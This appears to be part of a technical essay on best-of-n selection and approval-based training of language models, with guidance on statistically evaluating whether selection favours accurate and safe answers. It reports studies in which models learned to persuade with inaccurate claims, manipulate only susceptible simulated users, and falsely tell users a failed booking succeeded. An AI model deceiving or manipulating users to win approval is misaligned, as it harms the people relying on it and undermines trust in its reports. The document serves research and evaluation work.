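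An AI can win people's approval by changing their minds as well as by pleasing them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, used best-of-n to select for persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between people who had this conversation and a control group who did not.

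The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 12 candidates (20 in the third experiment), and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest. The score did not include accuracy, which the researchers measured separately by using a model with web search to rate 466,769 factual claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

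The conversations averaged about seven replies, each picked from 12 candidates. Each pick can move the distribution by up to log 12 − 11/12, or 1.57 nats, so an average conversation can move it by up to about 11 nats. A single pick would need about 160,000 candidates to move it as far.

The study varied several other things besides selection. The table gives each effect in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
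|---|---|---|
| Selecting the best of 12 replies (two Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning the same models on persuasive conversations | +0.3, within the range of chance | +4.9 |
| Prompting the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Ten times the computation in initial training, same later training | +1.8 | higher |
| Using GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

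Selection raised the persuasive effect of the smaller Llama model (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger system. For models that their developers had already trained heavily, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the scorer less to choose from.

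Selection reduced accuracy slightly, and prompting reduced it much more. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The large drop in accuracy between the two versions of GPT-4o came from changes OpenAI made in later training, which the researchers could not observe. When the later training was the same, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, so a model can be more persuasive without being less accurate.

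The number of claims seems to link persuasion to inaccuracy. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and selection moved opinions by 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Participants were paid to take part, and perhaps few people would otherwise sit through a nine-minute political argument with a chatbot. Still, a month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the initial shift.

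### Training for simulated customers, voters and readers

Recruiting tens of thousands of people is expensive, so some researchers use language models to simulate the audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members with different biographies, who each chose between two versions of each message. They then fine-tuned each writing model on the versions the majority chose. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

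GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct. These are the rates before and after training with the second method.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
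| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful, but most of the increases were small. El and Zou's abstract reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is an increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in a test set of 1,024. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method. Populist rhetoric is also a debatable measure, since a populist statement may be true.

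The audience did not consistently reward falsehood. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more after training, but their win rate rose by only about half a percentage point. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Some of the misconduct may therefore be a side effect of training on livelier prose.

Some of the results depended on how the audience was described. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles (age, sex, education and so on), the trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism still rose. But disinformation in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

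In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated chatbot users in tasks such as giving advice and making bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. In one task, an assistant told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Suppose, for illustration, that manipulation raises approval by 30 points among susceptible users and lowers it by 30 among the rest. Manipulating everyone would cut average approval by 28.8 points, while manipulating only the susceptible 2% would add 0.6. Training therefore favours targeting, and a developer who samples conversations at random will mostly see good behaviour.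 Extra safety training and AI judges that filtered out bad answers helped in some tasks but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

Researchers can use simulations like these to test what a model learns from a given pattern of approval, and can rerun them with one thing changed, but they can't use them to learn how common that pattern is among people. A simulated shopper never receives the product, so it can't check the claims made about it, and a simulated voter may prefer a statement because it resembles a language model's own style. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the effect.

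El and Zou tested one result on people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions and chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to the simulated result. This confirms that the training made the pitches more attractive to people. But nobody bought or used anything, so the test doesn't show that people would tolerate the false claims. If AI agents start doing the shopping, simulated customers will resemble real ones more closely.

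### Audiences that reward accuracy

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants did not prefer falsehoods, but they did not reliably penalise them either. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information. Inaccurate claims increased by 2.5 points, but persuasion did not increase. Across all conditions, false claims had no extra persuasive power once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

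True claims can also be persuasive. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had GPT-4 argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of GPT-4's claims and found nearly all of them true. However, the researchers chose which side GPT-4 argued, and a system that selects only for persuasion has no such guidance.

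The evidence is mixed on whether people value accuracy more when the stakes are higher. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that crowdworkers' comparisons in HH-RLHF favoured agreeable answers by 12.5 points in low-stakes conversations but only 2.9 in high-stakes ones. Among Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own questions, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3. Higher stakes may make people more careful when they judge answers to a stranger's problem, but more eager for reassurance when the problem is their own.

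Another option is to ask for the rating later. The user with the failed booking would give a thumbs-up at first, but a thumbs-down after getting to the restaurant. In the approval example, if waiting a week raised the share of users who notice a false answer from 10% to 50%, approval of the false answer would fall from 81% to 45%, below the 60% for a true one.

In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this that needs no waiting. Before rating a chatbot's advice, the evaluator sees a simulated account of what happened after the user followed it. Models trained this way to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses served users considerably better than models trained on immediate ratings, including in tests with people. The method works only as well as the simulation, which has to include the disappointing consequences of bad advice.

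Real outcomes avoid that problem but are noisy. If good career advice works out 60% of the time and bad advice 50%, a developer needs results from nearly 400 people for each kind of advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large company could collect that many results to compare two models, but not to judge a single answer. If the advice is dangerous, the developer would find out only after someone was hurt.

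Some false answers never lead to an outcome that would show users they are false. A person who spends a month on brain exercises can't observe what percentage of their brain they use, but they may well feel sharper and come back to give the answer a thumbs-up.

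## Measuring whether a selection procedure favours true and safe answers

Users approve of errors they never notice, so anyone deciding whether to accept a selection system has to check its answers against ground truth. It helps to write down in advance what would count as failing. For example, the system might fail if:

- selected answers are no more accurate than random drafts,
- selection lowers accuracy by more than three points in any important group of prompts, or
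- the rate of unsafe answers could plausibly be above 1%.

Without such a list, evaluators can easily find an excuse for whichever group went badly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this kind of advance commitment as best practice. It is guidance from nine countries and the European Union for outside evaluators.

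### Step one: build a labelled set

Most of the prompts should be a random sample of real use. But a type of prompt that makes up 1% of use would appear only about five times in a random sample of 500, so the evaluator adds prompts with false premises, hard questions, and requests that could lead to rare harms. The evaluator also includes harmless prompts on dangerous subjects, such as a novelist's question about poison, to check whether the system refuses too much.

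*WebGPT* (Nakano et al., 2021) offers a model for the false-premise group. The researchers took ten conspiracy theories and ten misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. The affirming question about the ten-percent myth was "How can I learn to use more than 10 percent of my brain?" Affirming questions tended to draw more inaccurate answers, although the researchers considered 60 questions too few for a firm conclusion.

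They marked an answer as inaccurate if they couldn't easily verify more than about a quarter of its central or specific claims. They recorded separately whether the answer affirmed or refuted the belief. Both labels are useful because an answer about brain exercises can contain many accurate claims without refuting the myth.

The labels should come from tests that weren't used to build the scorer, or from people who didn't help build it and who have the time and sources to check the answers. If the people labelling the answers had also supplied the scorer's training comparisons, their mistakes would count as correct answers.

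The evaluator also needs to choose n, thresholds and penalties on prompts that are separate from the final test. The International Network's guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, but adds that the absolute numbers of items matter more than the percentages. Nobody should look at the final set during tuning. Outside bodies can enforce this by keeping the data secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new testing programme in which the US standards agency NIST does this.

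### Step two: draw one pool and calculate every n

For each prompt, the evaluator draws N candidates, scores them and checks each against ground truth. As in the earlier method for choosing n, a single pool then gives the accuracy for every n up to N, because the candidate with the i-th lowest score wins a random draw of n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) ÷ C(N, n).

The denominator counts all possible groups of n candidates. The numerator counts the groups in which candidate i has the top score, because the other n − 1 members must all come from the i − 1 candidates below it.

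With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The lowest candidate wins none of them, the second-lowest wins one (against the lowest), the third-lowest wins two, and the top one wins three, so their probabilities of winning are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

Suppose only the lowest-scoring and third-lowest-scoring candidates are correct. Best-of-two is then right 0 + 2/6 = 33% of the time, while a random candidate is right 50% of the time. Five of the six pairs contain a correct candidate, so coverage is 83%. In general, if w of the N candidates are wrong, coverage is 1 − C(w, n) ÷ C(N, n). *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that the estimator equals coverage when the correctness labels are used as the scores.

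The estimator comes from *WebGPT*, where Nakano and colleagues used it to predict which answers people would prefer. They rated the selected answers with a second reward model, trained on separate data. This predicted human preferences well for up to 64 candidates, but they expected it to give overestimates for much larger pools, where selection would start to favour answers that the second model also overrated. Labels based on ground truth avoid this problem.

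Candidates with equal scores should be equally likely to be selected. If two of four candidates tie for the top score and the procedure selects the better of a random pair, each of the two should be selected with probability 5/12. Shah and Li (2026) warn in *Holdout Best-of-N* that a program that only sorts the scores will break ties by position in the file. This could make a useless scorer look good if the file lists correct answers last.

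Gui and colleagues applied the estimator to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on the programming benchmark MBPP+, the top eighth of answers by score was less accurate than the average answer. In three of those six, a single answer was more accurate than one selected from any larger number, and selecting from 32 lowered accuracy by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

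The researchers also chose a limit on n using half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. The limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations, but by less than one point across all 65. Most developers who run this check will find nothing wrong, but a few will avoid a large loss of accuracy. The check covers only values of n up to the pool size.

### Step three: compare random, selected and attainable accuracy

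The evaluator reports all three numbers and the share of attainable gain for each group of prompts. In this made-up example, everyday prompts make up 90% of use, and the other two groups make up 5% each.

| Group | Random | Selected | Coverage | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 80% | 88% | 96% | 0.50 |
| False premises | 60% | 43% | 99.9% | −0.42 |
| Hard questions | 20% | 26% | 50% | 0.20 |
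| Weighted by use | 76% | 83% | 94% | 0.37 |

The false-premise row uses the earlier example with three types of draft and n = 8. Its share is (43.04 − 60) ÷ (99.93 − 60), or about −0.42. This loss doesn't show in the weighted average because false premises are rare. An unweighted average of the groups would also be misleading, since the evaluator added extra prompts to the rare ones.

The share is unreliable when coverage is barely above random accuracy, because a small error in either number then changes the share greatly. It is also undefined for a prompt whose candidates are all right or all wrong, so it should be calculated from averages across a group of prompts, not by averaging the shares of individual prompts.

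For the harm group, the evaluator compares the unsafe rates of random and selected answers, and reports needless refusals alongside them.

### How precise the results are

If a system answers 72% of 500 prompts correctly, the standard error is

√(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 500) = 0.020,

or about two percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 68% to 76%. This treats the prompts as a sample from a wider population, which NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls generalized accuracy, as opposed to accuracy on the test questions alone. Someone deciding whether to release a system usually wants the wider figure.

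Labelling 64 candidates for each of 500 prompts gives 32,000 labels but only 500 independent units. As Shah and Li explain, repeated scores and candidates from one prompt do not count as extra prompts. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 500 per-prompt results divided by √500. It is usually somewhat below two points because the extra labels make each prompt's result less noisy.

Comparisons between two systems are tighter when both answer the same prompts. Suppose selector A is right on 360 of 500 prompts (72%) and selector B on 345 (69%). If they had answered different prompts, the three-point difference would have a standard error of 2.9 points and could easily be chance. But suppose that on the same prompts only A is right 30 times, only B is right 15 times, and they get the same result on the other 455. The standard error is then

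√(30 + 15 − (30 − 15)² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 = 0.013,

which gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 5.6 points in A's favour. Pairing helps because hard prompts lower both scores and easy ones raise both, so much of the variation between prompts cancels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting these paired differences, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that pairing can detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments. The same method applies to selected and random answers from one pool.

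Related prompts widen the interval. If the 500 prompts are 100 myths in five wordings each, and results for the same myth have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises from 2.0 to about 3.5 points. Treating each myth as one unit corrects for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

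Measuring rare harms takes the most data. If none of 500 selected answers is unsafe, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, because a system with that rate would produce no unsafe answers in a sample of 500 about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no failures.

When unsafe answers are rare, an AI grader's false alarms can also outnumber its correct flags. Suppose 0.5% of answers are unsafe, and the grader flags 90% of those but also 1% of the safe ones. It will flag 1.4% of all answers, and more than two-thirds of its flags will be false alarms. People therefore need to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged answers, so that the evaluator can estimate how often the grader misses unsafe answers and how often it flags safe ones, and correct for both.

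### Step four: test the scorer with persuasive wrong answers

An ordinary pool may contain too few persuasive errors to show how the scorer rates them. The evaluator can search for some, as Sharma and colleagues did when they picked sycophantic answers from thousands of drafts. The evaluator should search for correct answers in a similar way, so that the test doesn't compare a polished wrong answer with a bare correction. The evaluator then adds one persuasive wrong answer to each pool and counts how often the procedure selects it.

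Interpreting this result requires knowing how often such answers occur naturally. Suppose the planted answer wins 40% of the time, and one ordinary draft in a thousand is equally persuasive. With eight drafts, such an answer would win on about 0.3% of prompts. With 1,000 drafts, it would win on about 25%, assuming it did as well in the larger pool.

The evaluator also needs to know whether people catch the errors that remain after selection or training. Reviewers judge the system's answers from before and after, without knowing which are which and with the time and tools that real users would have. The evaluator then compares how often reviewers approve wrong answers from each set.

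Selection can improve accuracy and still increase the share of answers that are wrong but that people approve. Suppose it cuts wrong answers from 40% to 28%, but people's approval of wrong answers rises from 30% to 48%, about as much as Wen and colleagues found for programs after training. Accuracy is then 12 points higher, but the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved rises from 12.0% to 13.4%.

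This comparison needs a fairly large set of answers because it uses only the wrong ones. If 28% of 500 answers are wrong, the approval rate is calculated from 140 answers and has a standard error of about four percentage points. Selection may also remove obvious errors and leave subtle ones, which raises the approval rate without making any individual answer more convincing. Looking separately at prompts that the system gets wrong both before and after selection helps to distinguish this effect from wrong answers becoming more convincing.

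### Step five: keep measuring after release

A system that passes testing can fail later because users ask different questions or a developer changes one of its parts. The developer can save all the candidates for a random sample of live prompts and have people check the selected answer and one random candidate for each. If exactly one of the two is correct on 30% of prompts, checking 500 prompts gives a standard error of about 2.4 points for the gain from selection. A monthly check of this size would reveal a large drop in the gain, but not a decline of two points.

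The developer should also rerun the selection procedure on a fixed labelled set after every change, even one that seems trivial. Gui and colleagues had a reward model called Tulu score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, first with the question included and then with the answer alone. With the question included, accuracy was highest when Tulu chose among 64 answers. Without it, accuracy peaked at 4 answers and was six points lower at 256. This decline largely disappeared when they hid the question but kept the usual conversation layout, so the change of layout may have caused much of it.

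An outside provider may also serve a compressed or misconfigured version of a model, and average results may not reveal this, according to the International Network's guidance. The guidance recommends recording the model version, provider and settings with every run.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two checks from earlier work by Kaplan that would also suit this kind of monitoring. One compares two batches from the same unchanged model, which shows how large a difference arises by chance. The other introduces a known change and checks whether the test detects it. Without the second check, a month with no alarms could mean either that nothing went wrong or that the alarm doesn't work.

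### Claims that do not settle the matter

Developers often support a selection method with evidence that is easier to collect than evidence of accuracy or safety. Such evidence can be correct even when the method makes answers less accurate or less safe.

| Claim | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Selected answers get a higher reward | Picking the top score raises the score whatever the scorer measures |
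| Selected answers have a higher win rate | The judge may prefer style to truth, and a dangerous answer counts as only one loss |
| The scorer has high pairwise accuracy | The few answers with the very highest scores may be wrong |
| Coverage is high | The scorer may not pick the correct candidate |
| Average accuracy rose | Accuracy may have fallen on false premises or hard questions |

A higher reward can even come from noise. Suppose eight drafts are equally good, and a judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The winning score will average 1.42 above the drafts' true quality, although the winner is no better than the other drafts. Shah and Li show that scoring the winner again removes this inflation, provided the new score is independent of those used for selection. An evaluator who already has several scores for each draft can use some to select and the rest to evaluate.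 But rescoring by the same judge corrects only for luck, not for the judge's biases, such as a preference for falsehoods.

A claim of high pairwise accuracy is better evidence than the other claims in the table. In Gui and colleagues' tests on real answers, pairwise accuracy was almost as good as their measure of the top-scoring answers at predicting where limiting n would help. A developer can reasonably use it to reject weak scorers before running a full test.

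However, the comparisons must be between answers to the same prompt, because best-of-n chooses among those. A scorer that gives high scores to every answer on easy tasks and low scores to every answer on hard ones can look good at spotting correct answers when an evaluator pools all the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that correct attempts outscored wrong ones 79% of the time across all tasks, but 75% of the time within a task.
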